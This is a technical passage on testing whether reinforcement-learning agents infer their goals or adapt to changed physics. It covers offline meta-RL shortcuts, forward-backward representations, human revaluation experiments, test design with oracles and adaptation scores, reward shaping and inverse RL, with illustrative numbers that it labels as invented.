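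Improvement across episodes isn't enough to show that an agent is inferring its goal. In another task with the same system, the instruction named both the fruit and the vessel, for example an apple and a bowl, so the robot had nothing to learn about the goal. Between the first and fourth episodes, success still rose from 40% to 60% for apples and from 27% to 67% for starfruit, with 15 runs for each. Grapes started and ended at 60%. The researchers' explanation is that apples and starfruit need a precise grip, while a small, soft grape can tolerate an imprecise one. Overall, the robot improved about as much as one would hope for from an agent that was inferring its goal.

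### When the data give the task away

Both experiments prevented the recorded behaviour from revealing the goal, one with a random walk and the other with paired scores. Many offline learning systems, which train on stored data without acting, lack this precaution. Designers often record a different expert for each training task, and Li and colleagues recognized that the expert's movements can then reveal the task.

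Let φ again be the hidden goal, and let π_φ be the policy that collected the data for it. If the physics is the same in all tasks, the probability of each goal after reading a recording τ is

$$p(\phi\mid\tau)\;\propto\;p(\phi)\prod_{t}\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,R_\phi(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)$$

An agent that collects its own experience has no access to φ and chooses its actions using only what it has observed, so the first factor is the same for every goal and cancels. Humplik and colleagues prove this for their agents, whose belief about the task depends only on what happened, whichever policy produced it. If a different policy collects the data for each task, the first factor doesn't cancel, and a network can learn to rely on it.

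Suppose that the stored episodes in the grid come from two experts, one for each rewarded colour, and that each expert touches the correct block 90% of the time. A network could identify the rewarded colour in 99.9% of the recordings by counting which colour the expert touched more often in ten rounds, without using the rewards. It would then gain very little in training from learning to use them, as with a lamp that is almost always right.

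The shortcut fails when such a network has to act. Suppose blue is rewarded and the agent happens to touch red first. It receives 0, but its memory now holds a touch of red, which in the recordings was a sign that red was rewarded, so it touches red again. Each touch strengthens this mistaken inference. The agent scores 0 in that episode, although it has memory, receives its rewards and trained with both goals. Over many episodes with random first touches, it averages 5, the same as an agent that always touches red.

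*Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2022) tests for this problem by having the agent infer a new task from a recording made by a collector trained on a different task. All the methods compared did worse than with recordings from a collector trained on the same task. Two earlier methods, FOCAL and a version of PEARL for stored data, almost failed to infer the task when the target was a running speed. CORRO, the paper's method, did much better. In the speed task, the collector's behavior is especially likely to reveal the target, because a well-trained collector runs at that speed.

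One remedy is to penalize the network when its summary of the task makes the collector's actions too easy to predict. *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does roughly this, on the principle that a task summary should be independent of the collecting policy, and reports better results than earlier methods on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. But a summary that includes the goal can't be fully independent of the policy if each collector is an expert at its own task, since anyone who knows that blue is rewarded can also predict that the expert will touch blue. A very strong penalty would therefore remove information about the goal too.

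*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models* (2026) argues that this problem gets worse when rewards are rare, because few entries in a recording then identify the task. In the grid, most steps touch no block and earn nothing whichever colour is rewarded, but every step the expert takes towards a block hints at which colour that is.

### Judging a task by its dynamics alone

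Ma, Zhong and Wang (2025) argue in *Behavior-agnostic Task Inference for Robust Offline In-context Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier methods learn to approximate Bayes' rule on their training data, and so absorb the collectors' habits. Their method, BATI, instead learns a model of how the world responds to actions, then looks for the task that makes the recorded responses most probable. It focuses "purely on dynamics", so the collector's reasons for choosing an action don't matter. In simulated robot tasks, BATI outperformed other methods when the recordings came from unfamiliar collectors, even with a lot of noise.

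If "dynamics" means only what happens next, the method selects the task description z with the highest value of

$$\sum_t \log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,z)$$

In the grid, this would identify the wind from any recording with enough steps on open floor, whether the collector was an expert or moved at random. It can't identify the colour, because episodes that reward red have the same physics as episodes that reward blue, so both descriptions give the same sum however long the recording is. The same is true of a hidden running speed or place. Improving the model wouldn't help, because the information isn't in the next state.

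The tie disappears if the model also predicts rewards, which adds the term log p(r_t | s_t, a_t, z) to the sum. A single touch of red with a reward of 0 then rules out the task that rewards touching red. Ma and colleagues want their agents to cope with "unseen objectives", and when objectives differ only in the reward, the dynamics must include rewards for this to work.

Even with the reward term, such a method needs a recording that contains the evidence. Ignoring the collector's behaviour keeps an agent from being misled by it, but if the collector never touched a block, both colours remain equally probable.

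### Accepting a reward instead of inferring it

Other agents can switch to almost any new goal at test time without inferring anything about it. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the aim as pre-training an agent on recordings without rewards so that it can immediately handle any new reward function. Behaviour foundation models are the main family of such systems, and forward-backward representations are a leading example.

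The idea rests on a separation between where a policy goes and what those places are worth. Let M^π(s, a, s′) be how often the agent can expect to visit s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy π, with later visits counting for less. For a reward r that depends on the state, the value of that action is

$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M^{\pi}(s,a,s')\,r(s')$$

M contains the physics but no reward. Training learns two networks, F (forward) and B (backward), whose outputs are lists of numbers. It does so for a whole family of policies π_z, each labelled by another list of numbers, z. With ρ(s′) for how common a state is in the recordings, the two networks approximate M:

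$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

Putting this into the formula for the value gives

$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}z_r,\qquad z_r=\sum_{s'}\rho(s')\,r(s')\,B(s')$$

Training also makes each policy π_z choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. When z = z_r, this quantity is the policy's own value for the action under reward r, and a policy that always chooses the action with the highest such value is optimal. To adopt a new goal, the system therefore only has to compute one average, which it can do before acting.

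Suppose the recordings from a windless grid contain 1,000 moments, including 50 touches of red and 50 of blue. If the designer specifies a reward of 1 for touching red, the system applies that rule to all 1,000 moments, and z_r is 0.05 times B(touching red). If blue is rewarded instead, z_r is 0.05 times B(touching blue). The agent goes straight to the correct colour in round one and scores 10, while a goal-inferring agent without a lamp averages at most 9.5.

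The agent does better because the designer has already specified the goal, either by supplying the reward function or by labelling the stored moments with their rewards. The agent never has to decide what to try, holds no belief about the colour and can't be surprised by a failed touch. In this report's terms it is a goal-told agent with an unusually flexible input, since its goal comes as a list of scored examples instead of a lamp or an instruction. Researchers still call the calculation of z_r "task inference", as in the title of *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), so the phrase alone doesn't show that an agent discovered anything.

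This agent can take on new goals but can't adapt to new physics, the reverse of a robot that adapts to any friction but has only one goal. F stores where actions lead under the physics of the recordings. If an east wind now pushes the agent past red and onto blue, z_r stays the same, because its formula doesn't include the wind. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* found that forward-backward representations can't distinguish worlds with different physics, and that training on a mixture of such worlds makes the policies interfere with each other. The paper's solution was to add a transformer that estimates the physics from recent experience. Like the Adaptive Agent, the resulting agent infers the physics but is told the reward.

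*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) removes the labelled recordings instead. The agent starts without the reward function, collects rewards by acting, and keeps track of which reward functions are still plausible. It evaluates its options optimistically under these functions, so uncertain ones look worth trying. This is goal inference in the full sense, although the designers supplied the rule for updating the estimate rather than having the network learn it. In the grid, such an agent would again use its first touch to find out which colour is rewarded.

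## How can a test vary the goal and the physics separately?

The agents described so far differ in their training, inputs and test tasks, so comparing them can't show which difference made one agent infer its goal and another ignore it. A cleaner experiment changes one part of a task and keeps the rest the same. Psychologists have done this for decades to find out what rats and people store when they learn a task.

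### Revaluation experiments

In a typical experiment, a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. The experimenter then lets the rat eat until it no longer wants food, and counts how often it presses the lever when pressing no longer brings any. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) reports that rats tend to press less after moderate training, so they seem to have been pressing to get the food. After extensive training, they tend to keep pressing, as if out of habit.

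Other experiments change the reward and the dynamics separately. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) recasts two maze experiments by the psychologist Edward Tolman as grid worlds. In latent learning, the agent wanders through a maze and then learns that a reward has appeared in one place, which changes only the reward function. In the detour task, the agent learns the shortest route to a reward and then a barrier closes that route, which changes only the dynamics. Both tasks test whether the agent's first choice back at the start is already correct.

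In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested people on changes to the goal and changes to the physics in one task. Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024) describe the task's three phases in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*. The point values here are invented.

1. **Learning.** Participants see two sequences of pictures, 1→3→5 and 2→4→6. Picture 5 gives 10 points and picture 6 gives 1.
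2. **Relearning.** The sequences now start at pictures 3 and 4, and one thing is different. In reward revaluation, the rewards have swapped, so picture 5 gives 1 point and picture 6 gives 10. In transition revaluation, the rewards are the same as before, but picture 3 now leads to 6 and picture 4 leads to 5.
3. **Test.** Participants choose between pictures 1 and 2, which they have not seen since the change.

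Picture 1 was worth 10 points and picture 2 was worth 1. Either change reverses these values, so a participant who understands the change should now choose picture 2.

A model-free learner stores only the total reward it expects from each picture. During relearning it revises its values for pictures 3 and 4, but it never sees pictures 1 and 2, so it still chooses picture 1 after either change. A model-based learner stores each step and each reward and works out the total when it has to choose, so it chooses correctly in both tests.

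A learner with a successor representation falls between the two. It stores how often it can expect to see each later picture, which is M, the quantity that forward-backward representations approximate. To value a picture, the learner multiplies these numbers by the current rewards and adds the results.

After the rewards are swapped, M still links picture 1 to picture 5, which now gives 1 point, so the learner switches to picture 2. After the transitions are swapped, the learner finds out that picture 3 leads to picture 6, but M's entry for picture 1 still points to picture 5. The learner therefore values picture 1 at 10 and makes the wrong choice.

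| Learner | Choice after the rewards swap | Choice after the transitions swap |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | 2 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| Model-based | 2 (right) | 2 (right) |
| Plans well, but always wants to reach picture 5 | 1 (wrong) | 2 (right) |

The last row is a fixed-goal agent that adapts to physics. I added it to the psychologists' learners because it is the only one of the four that handles changed transitions but not changed rewards. An experiment that tested only one kind of change could not distinguish it from one of the other learners.

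People performed well above chance but far from perfectly after either change, and slightly better when the rewards had changed. A mixture of model-free and model-based learning would not explain that difference, so Momennejad and colleagues proposed that people combine model-based learning with a successor representation. Giallanza and colleagues reproduced the human pattern with a neural network that retrieves stored events similar to the current situation, so the pattern alone is not enough to identify the mechanism.

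Another, simpler explanation is that people might learn new rewards faster than new transitions. To test this, the 2017 study included a third kind of change, called policy revaluation, in which a large reward appears in a place that the best policy had seldom visited. Only a reward changes, but the successor representation's M for that place is close to zero, so the new reward hardly affects its choice at the start. People did worse on policy revaluation than on ordinary reward changes, as the successor representation predicts.

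In a larger replication, *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) ran a similar task online with 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers. They checked the 2017 findings on the 130 low-risk drinkers who played in a virtual apartment and collected hidden cash. These participants again adapted far better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. When the transitions changed, they switched paths hardly more often than in a control condition where the best path stayed the same. Unlike the 2017 participants, they did as well on policy revaluation as on the other reward changes.

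Musial and colleagues found two explanations that fit. Participants may plan with a model and learn rewards faster than transitions, or they may use a successor representation built for a policy that moves at random and so occasionally visits every place. The successor representation fitted the choices slightly better, but the data aren't enough to decide between the two.

They had also simulated each type of learner in their task beforehand, and found that the ordinary successor representation showed its expected pattern only if it discounted later rewards heavily. With weak discounting, it failed after every kind of change. A similar check is easy to do for the grid. Before training anything, a designer can write a fixed-goal agent and a goal-inferring agent by hand and check that the planned tests distinguish them.

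### Eight training conditions and four tests

Experimenters who test people can't control what they learned beforehand, but the designer of an artificial agent controls both its training and the test, so they can find out which kind of variety in training produces which kind of adaptation. In the grid without a lamp, each of the three factors has a fixed and a varied version.

| Factor | Fixed in training | Varied in training | Test |
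|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Red always pays | Red or blue pays, each in half the episodes | Both colours pay equally often |
| Physics | Still air | Still air or wind from one of four sides | An east wind |
| Layout | The same walls in every episode | New walls in every episode | Walls the agent has never seen |

Combining the versions gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 training conditions. Every agent has memory and receives its latest reward as an input. After training, the designer freezes each agent's weights and gives it four tests. One test uses the basic settings (red gives the reward, the air is still and the walls are the same as in fixed-layout training), and each of the other three changes only the factor in one row of the table. Eight conditions with four tests each give 32 results, each averaged over many training runs.

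The most interesting agents are those whose goal never varied in training. The rules "touch red" and "touch red, but switch after a failure" score equally well for them, but an agent that has had to adapt to the wind might be more likely to learn the second rule. An experiment can test this by comparing agents trained with fixed physics to agents trained with varied physics, keeping the goal fixed for both.

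### Keeping the colour independent of everything else

The design fails if the wind or the walls reveal which colour is rewarded. This can happen by accident when a designer leaves a combination out of training to test the agent on it later. If the designer leaves out episodes where blue is rewarded in an east wind, red is rewarded in every east wind the agent sees. The agent can then learn to always touch red in an east wind and fail the held-out test, although it may be excellent at inferring its goal. Holding out a value of one factor, such as a stronger wind, is safer than holding out a combination of two.

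In a small set of stored training levels, the wind can also predict the rewarded colour by chance. Suppose there are 20 stored episodes, four for each of the five wind conditions, and a coin toss decides the rewarded colour in each. The chance that all four episodes in one condition have the same colour is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8. The chance of this in at least one of the five conditions is 1 − (7/8)⁵, or about 49%. With more episodes per wind, this soon becomes unlikely, but the walls still identify each stored level, and a large network can memorize which colour goes with which walls. Copying every stored layout ten times, once for each pairing of wind and colour, prevents both problems.

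### Oracles and wiped memories

A low score on the goal test could mean that the agent did not work out the colour or that it could not reach the right block. A goal oracle, which receives the rewarded colour as an input but has to work out the wind for itself, can distinguish the two. It trains in the same worlds as the tested agent, except that each colour must be rewarded in some of them. Otherwise it could learn to ignore the colour input. If the goal oracle also does badly when blue is rewarded, the problem is skill at reaching the block. A physics oracle works the same way but receives the wind as an input and has to work out the colour.

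The third comparison uses the tested agent itself but wipes its memory at the start of every round, so whatever it can still do must come from its weights and from what it observes within the round. The designer also has to blank the reward input at that point. Otherwise, the agent could follow the rule "touch red, unless the last reward was 0, in which case touch blue". When blue is rewarded, it would alternate between red and blue and score 5. When red is rewarded, it would score 10. Its average of 7.5 would beat the 5 of an agent that always touches red, even though it remembers nothing between rounds.

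### Equal difficulty

If a change of goal greatly lowers an agent's score while a change of wind barely affects it, the agent may seem better at physics only because the wind test was easier. Two changes with the same numerical setting can differ in difficulty. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a benchmark with a simulated running cheetah, where random noise of the same size reduced the agent's return by 84% when applied to its observations but by 34% when applied to its actions.

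A better measure is how much an agent loses by ignoring the changed factor, which is the gap between the oracle and the best agent that can't adapt. In the grid, the designer can adjust the wind's strength until this gap is about the same for the wind and the colour.

The agent should also get evidence about the colour and the wind at a similar speed. It can identify the colour from one touch, but the wind takes longer because it pushes the agent after only half of its moves. If the agent takes six steps over open floor to reach a block, the chance that it feels no push on the way is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. By the end of round one, the agent almost always has enough evidence about both.

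### An adaptation score

The goal and the physics need separate measures. In the wind test, an agent that doesn't know which colour is rewarded will get more reward after its first touch, even if it learns nothing about the wind. So the goal test should measure the share of rounds in which the agent touches the rewarded block, and the wind test should measure how directly it reaches whichever block it touches. A suitable measure of directness is the number of moves the shortest route would take in still air, divided by the number the agent makes.

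For either measure, let a₁ be the agent's average in round one, ā its average over the later rounds, and ō the oracle's average over the same later rounds. The adaptation score is

$$A=\frac{\bar a-a_1}{\bar o-a_1}$$

A is the agent's gain since round one divided by the gap between the oracle's score and the agent's round-one score. The gap is measured from the agent's first round because an oracle that already knows the answer does not improve. A score of 0 means the agent did not adapt, and a score of 1 means it fully caught up with the oracle.

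All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Agent | Test | Round one | Later rounds | Oracle, later rounds | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red always paid in training | Goal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Red always paid in training | Wind | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both colours paid in training | Goal | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Both colours paid in training | Wind | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
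| Both colours paid, memory wiped | Goal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Both colours paid, memory wiped | Wind | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The calculation for the third row is (0.95 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50) = 0.45 / 0.48 = 0.94. The small gain in the last row is plausible because the agent's starting position in a round is a weak clue to the wind.

The wind scores are less precise than the goal scores. An error of 0.02 in the later rounds changes the goal score by about 0.04 but the wind score by 0.10, because there is less to gain from learning the wind. When the walls are visible, a good agent may plan its route from the opening view and be as efficient in round one as in round ten, which makes the formula 0/0. For the layout test, the useful result is therefore the round-one efficiency.

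Comparing goal test scores across all eight conditions would show whether varied physics teaches an agent to check its goal. The scores below, also invented, show how the results would differ under two hypotheses.

| What varied in training | A on the goal test if agents learn to infer only what varied | A on the goal test if any variety teaches some general adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
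| Layout | 0 | 0.2 |
| Physics | 0 | 0.3 |
| Physics and layout | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal, with or without the others | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the general-adaptation hypothesis is right, varying the physics raises the score by 0.3 for agents whose goal never varied, whether or not the layout also varies. The analyst should calculate the effect for these agents separately, because agents trained with both colours have little left to gain, and averaging over all eight conditions would shrink the effect to 0.15.

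Averages over training runs can also mislead because, when two rules work equally well in training, the random seed may decide which one the agent learns. This happened with the colour channels in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes. An average of 0.5 could come from a hundred agents that each adapt halfway, or from fifty that adapt fully and fifty that don't adapt at all, and telling these cases apart requires each agent's score.

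### Different rewards, the same behaviour

Even a perfect set of tests can observe only what the agent does, and different reward functions can lead to the same best actions. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a large class of such cases, called potential-based shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add this extra reward to every step from s to s′:

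$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode of T steps, all the terms in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is 0 at the end of the episode, the total extra reward is −Φ(s₀). It depends only on where the agent started, so it can't change which actions are best.

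In the grid, let γ be 1 and let Φ be −0.1 times the distance to the red block, returning to 0 when the round ends. Each step towards red now earns 0.1 and each step away loses 0.1. An agent that starts six cells from red collects 0.6 extra points in total, whichever block it ends up touching. The reward function now appears to favour getting closer to red, but the best policy does not change.

The calculation holds for any dynamics, so two ideal agents with these two reward functions would act identically in every wind and every maze. No choice of test levels could separate them, but for most purposes this ambiguity is harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, conversely, if an extra reward does not have this form, adding it changes the best policy for some dynamics and some original reward. Any other ambiguity may therefore be detectable in the right world.

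### Using the physics to measure the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Behaviour in a single world can fit more than one reward function. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh addressed this ambiguity by letting the experimenter change the dynamics and watch the same agent, with the same reward function, in each new world.

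A variant of the grid shows why this helps. Suppose an agent values touching red at 1 and touching blue at an unknown amount v between 0 and 1. On open floor in still air, it always goes to red, so its behaviour gives no information about v. Now suppose the only way to red passes a pit that ends the round with no reward. The wind blows the agent into the pit with probability p, and the agent knows p. Blue is safe to reach. The expected value of trying for red is 1 − p, so the agent goes for red if v is less than 1 − p and for blue if v is greater.

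With p = 0.5, the agent's choice shows whether v is below or above 0.5. If it goes for red, the experimenter next sets p to 0.75 to test whether v is below 0.25. Each new world halves the remaining range, so ten worlds locate v to within 0.001. Amin and Singh proved more generally that if the experimenter can choose any dynamics, a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically is enough to recover the reward function up to its scale and a constant, which behaviour cannot determine. If only a fixed collection of worlds is available, choosing the most informative one at each step is close to the best strategy.

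The method assumes that the agent has one goal in all these worlds and acts on it nearly perfectly. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied would violate the first assumption, because the maze's layout influenced whether it went for the cheese or the corner. Testing in a few more worlds can reveal such an agent. If it risks the pit for red when p is 0.75 but chooses blue when p is 0.25, no single value of v explains both choices.

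A persistent choice of red may also reflect a strong belief rather than a fixed goal. Suppose red was the right block in 99% of an agent's training episodes, and the reward signal was wrong 10% of the time. The initial odds that red is right are 99 to 1. Each failed touch of red divides them by 9, giving 11 to 1, then about 1.2 to 1, then about 0.14 to 1. An ideal goal-inferring agent would therefore try blue only after three failed touches of red. A three-round test could not distinguish it from an agent that always touches red, but a ten-round test would.

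### Choosing the test levels

The argument about winds and pits also applies to the choice of levels. A level is informative when the agent's possible goals would lead to different actions in it, so the designer should begin by listing those goals. For an agent in the grid, four obvious candidates are to touch red, the colour that has been rewarded, the block further east, or the nearer block. Two kinds of level are enough to distinguish them. In both, touching blue is rewarded, and the agent has already had a chance to learn this.

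| Positions of the blocks | Touch red | Touch the colour that has paid | Touch the eastern block | Touch the nearer block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue further east, red nearer | Red | Blue | Blue | Red |
| Red further east, blue nearer | Red | Blue | Red | Blue |

Each candidate gives a different pair of answers. Thousands of poorly chosen levels could still fail to distinguish two candidates, for example if the red block were always the nearer one. With more candidates, the designer can follow Amin and Singh's method and keep adding the level that splits the remaining candidates most evenly.

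These levels closely resemble the distinguishing levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues added to training. But a test level is useful whenever the candidate goals lead to different actions, even if pursuing the proxy goal doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

Real agents make mistakes and may combine several goals, so each kind of level needs many repetitions with different walls. The designer should also run every level in still air and in wind. If an agent's answers differ between still air and wind even though the evidence about the colour is the same, its goal depends on the physics.

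### A taxonomy of changes, and the missing experiment

Wibowo and colleagues offer the most complete vocabulary for tests of this kind. They divide one step of interaction into five parts, and a shift is a change in at least one of them:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\;p(o\mid s)\;p(a\mid s,o)\;p(s'\mid s,a)\;p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

The factors describe the starting state, the agent's observation, its action, the next state and the reward. A change in the action factor, called policy implementation, means that the same trained policy chooses differently, for example because it runs at lower numerical precision. Changes are also grouped by when they occur: between training and testing, during ongoing interaction, or both. The first category includes cases where an agent with fixed weights uses memory to adapt to a task that differs from its training tasks.

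In the grid, the wind belongs to the dynamics. The walls belong to the starting state, under the convention that a layout set at the start of an episode is part of that state. The rewarded colour is harder to classify. It can be described as a reward function that differs between episodes, or as a hidden fact in the starting state, with the rule "touch the rewarded colour" staying the same.

Wibowo and colleagues generally use the second description. They classify the hidden mazes and targets of the original RL² experiments, and a cheetah with new target speeds, as changes in the starting state. They list only one of the eleven studies they classify under a changed reward. Both descriptions are mathematically sound, but a reader who looked only for changed rewards would miss most of the tests of goal inference.

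The researchers found no earlier study that changed each of the five parts in one environment during ongoing interaction, so they ran one. Agents trained with three standard algorithms learned to reach a target on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles. The researchers changed one part after 250 of 400 episodes. To change the dynamics, they made the obstacles move. To change the reward, they raised the penalty for each step from 0.0001 to 0.1, and cut both the penalty for hitting an obstacle and the bonus for reaching the target from 10 to 1.

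DQN, which learns from stored experience, recovered better from moving obstacles than from any other change, while PPO, which learns from fresh experience, recovered worst from them. The experiment used five runs per condition, and several differences between algorithms were small compared with the variation between runs.

But it gives little evidence about goal inference. The target was worth reaching before and after the reward change, so an agent that ignored the change would still head for it. In the grid with coloured blocks, the equivalent would be a reward of 0.1 for red instead of 1. The agents also kept updating their weights after the change, so their recovery was not in-context adaptation.

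Their summary score, the shift adaptation score, also differs from A. It combines performance before and after the change with the time needed to recover, and does not use an oracle. Suppose a strong wind makes it impossible to succeed in more than 60% of episodes, and an agent that used to succeed every time drops to 60% at once and stays there. With a recovery target of 90%, as in their experiment, its shift adaptation score is about 0.47, although no agent could do better. A comparison with an oracle would show this. But their score can still be used when nobody knows what changed, which makes an oracle impossible.

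No published study appears to have combined every training condition with every test. Wibowo and colleagues trained every agent in a single unchanging world, then changed one factor at a time in the test. Fang and Rajan never varied the physics, and the Adaptive Agent always received its goal as an input.

The grid version would need a modest amount of computing time. Eight training conditions with a hundred seeds each make 800 runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed 40 minutes for one run in a five-by-five maze, and at that rate 800 runs would take about 22 days on a single graphics processor. Agents with memory would probably take longer to train, and the oracles would add more runs.

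## What does changing the goal in the middle of an episode show?

An agent can find the rewarded colour in round one and never check it again. A designer can test whether it keeps checking by changing the goal partway through an episode, with the agent's weights fixed and its memory of earlier rewards intact.

What a goal change in the middle of an episode shows depends on whether a signal announces it. If the lamp in the grid turns blue when blue starts to earn reward, an agent can succeed by following the lamp. Without the lamp, the agent can detect the change only from its rewards. Run and Ding treat these as tests of different abilities. When a clean signal announces every change, success mostly shows that an agent uses the signal, while hidden changes test whether it explores and revises its beliefs.

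### Changes that the agent's input announces

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues changed an agent's goal mid-episode. They used the first version of XLand, the simulated 3D world in which DeepMind later trained the Adaptive Agent. Their agent received its goal as an input at every step, and in training that goal had never changed during an episode.

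The researchers sampled 500 tasks, each with a simple goal such as being near a purple sphere, and kept the other players idle. Episodes lasted 1,350 steps instead of the usual 900. For the first 450 steps the agent had one goal, and its score didn't count. Then the researchers put a different goal into its input and scored the remaining 900 steps. They also ran the same agent with its memory wiped when the goal changed, as if a new episode had begun. The agent scored almost the same with and without the memory wipe.

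The old goal left no visible trace, but the agent in this test was told its goal. The new goal was in the agent's input from the first step on which it applied. Training used the reward to adjust the agent's weights, but the reward was never an input, so the agent could not compare the goal it was given with what was actually rewarded. We can predict without an experiment that if the researchers had changed the reward function but not the input, the agent's observations and behaviour would have stayed the same.

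The comparison with a wiped memory can also be ambiguous. An agent that has explored a world for 450 steps should do better than one that has not, so equal scores could mean either that its memory didn't help or that the benefit of knowing the map offset some harm from remembering the old goal.

The same agent could also change its target when its goal had not changed. In one episode, its goal could be met in three ways, including putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. The agent was heading for the floor, but about two and a half seconds in, a yellow sphere came into view and it took the pyramid to the sphere instead. An observer who could not see the goal input might have recorded a goal change.

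*Contextual Control without Memory Growth in a Context-Switching Task* (Kim, 2026) shows how an agent can cope with a change of goal without any signal and still infer nothing from rewards. The agent moves through a nine-by-nine maze with two possible targets and sees only the nine cells around it. A binary token shows which target currently counts. The token flips once per episode, at step 25 in one version of the task and at step 30 in the other, which reverses the order of the targets. Reaching the second target counts only if the agent has already reached the first.

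Kim trained ten agents of each type on each version. All ten agents that received the token as an ordinary input solved both versions. Another type had extra memory units instead of the token, and how many of these agents solved both phases depended on how many units they had.

| Agent | Switch at step 25 | Switch at step 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Token as an input | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| No token, 8 extra memory units | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
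| No token, 16 extra | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| No token, 32 extra | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| No token, 64 extra | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The agents without a token also had no reward input, only their view of the nearby cells and their memory. They could succeed because the order of the targets and the time of the switch were the same in every episode of their training. A network that keeps a rough count of its steps can use that count as a goal cue and learn "go to the first target, then to the second" as a fixed routine. When Kim tried switch times that had not occurred in training, the agents generalized only partially, and better for one order of targets than for the other.

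A designer who wants to test inference should draw the switch times at random, as psychologists do. In *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias decision behavior* (2026), people chose between two options that rewarded them 70% and 30% of the time. The odds swapped without warning, after at least 15 trials and then with a 20% chance on each trial, so swaps were about 20 trials apart on average. Counting trials helps a little in such a task, but participants still need to watch the rewards.

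### How fast an ideal learner would switch

An agent's response to a hidden change of goal should be compared with a perfect learner's, because even a perfect learner takes time to notice the change. Suppose that in the grid the right block gives a reward 80% of the time and the wrong block 20%, so one failed touch proves little. A failure on red is four times as likely if blue is the right block (0.8) as if red is (0.2), so each failure divides the odds in favour of red by four. Each reward from red multiplies them by four. Touching blue would give equally strong evidence, so the learner gains nothing by experimenting and should touch whichever block is more likely to be right.

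A learner that is 99% sure of red and believes that the goal never changes within an episode starts with odds of 99 to 1 for red. Successive failures lower those odds to 24.75, 6.19, 1.55 and 0.39, so it still prefers red after three failures and switches to blue after the fourth.

Another learner expects a 5% chance of a change before each new round. After updating its probability p for red on the latest result, it allows for a change:

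$$p' = 0.95\,p + 0.05\,(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.9\,p$$

This learner can never start a round more than 95% sure of anything. After a long run of rewards from red, its belief in red settles at about 93%, or odds of 14.3 to 1, where the effect of another reward and the allowance for a change cancel out. One failure cuts the odds to 3.6 to 1, or 78%, and the allowance lowers that to 75%. A second failure lowers it to 43%, which the allowance raises to 44%, and the learner switches to blue.

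| Probability that red is right | Expects no change | Expects a 5% chance per round |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 99% | 93% |
| After one failure | 96% | 75% |
| After two | 86% | 44% |
| After three | 61% | Has switched |
| After four | 28% | Has switched |

These counts assume that the failures come in a row. After the change, red still gives a reward 20% of the time, and for the learner that expects no change, each reward cancels one failure. Failures outnumber rewards by 0.6 per round on average, so this learner needs 4/0.6, or about 6.7 rounds, to build up a surplus of four failures. The other learner nearly always needs two failures in a row, which takes (1 + 0.8)/0.8², or about 2.8 rounds on average.

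The gap between the two learners widens if the goal changes later. Starting from even odds, a learner that expects no change has seen about three more rewards than failures after five rounds, which makes it 98.5% sure that red is right. After twenty rounds the surplus is about twelve. If the goal then changes, the learner needs thirteen net failures to prefer blue, which takes about 22 rounds, roughly as long as it spent learning the old goal. The learner that expects changes still needs only about three rounds, because its confidence stopped growing long before the change. But it also has false alarms, since any two touches in a row have a 4% chance of both failing while red is still right.

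So whether a delay of 22 rounds is a flaw depends on the agent's training. If the goal sometimes changed in training, the tester should compare the agent with the fast learner. If it never did, the slow learner is the ideal, and the delay only reflects what the agent learned to expect.

When the right option is always rewarded and the wrong one never is, an agent that knows the options can swap needs only one unrewarded choice to know it should switch. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) compared 32 people with three macaques on that task. People switched after 96% of unrewarded choices and the macaques after 71%. The macaques typically adapted over several trials, so they were inferring the goal more slowly than the ideal, but they clearly didn't have a fixed preference.

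### Measuring the recovery

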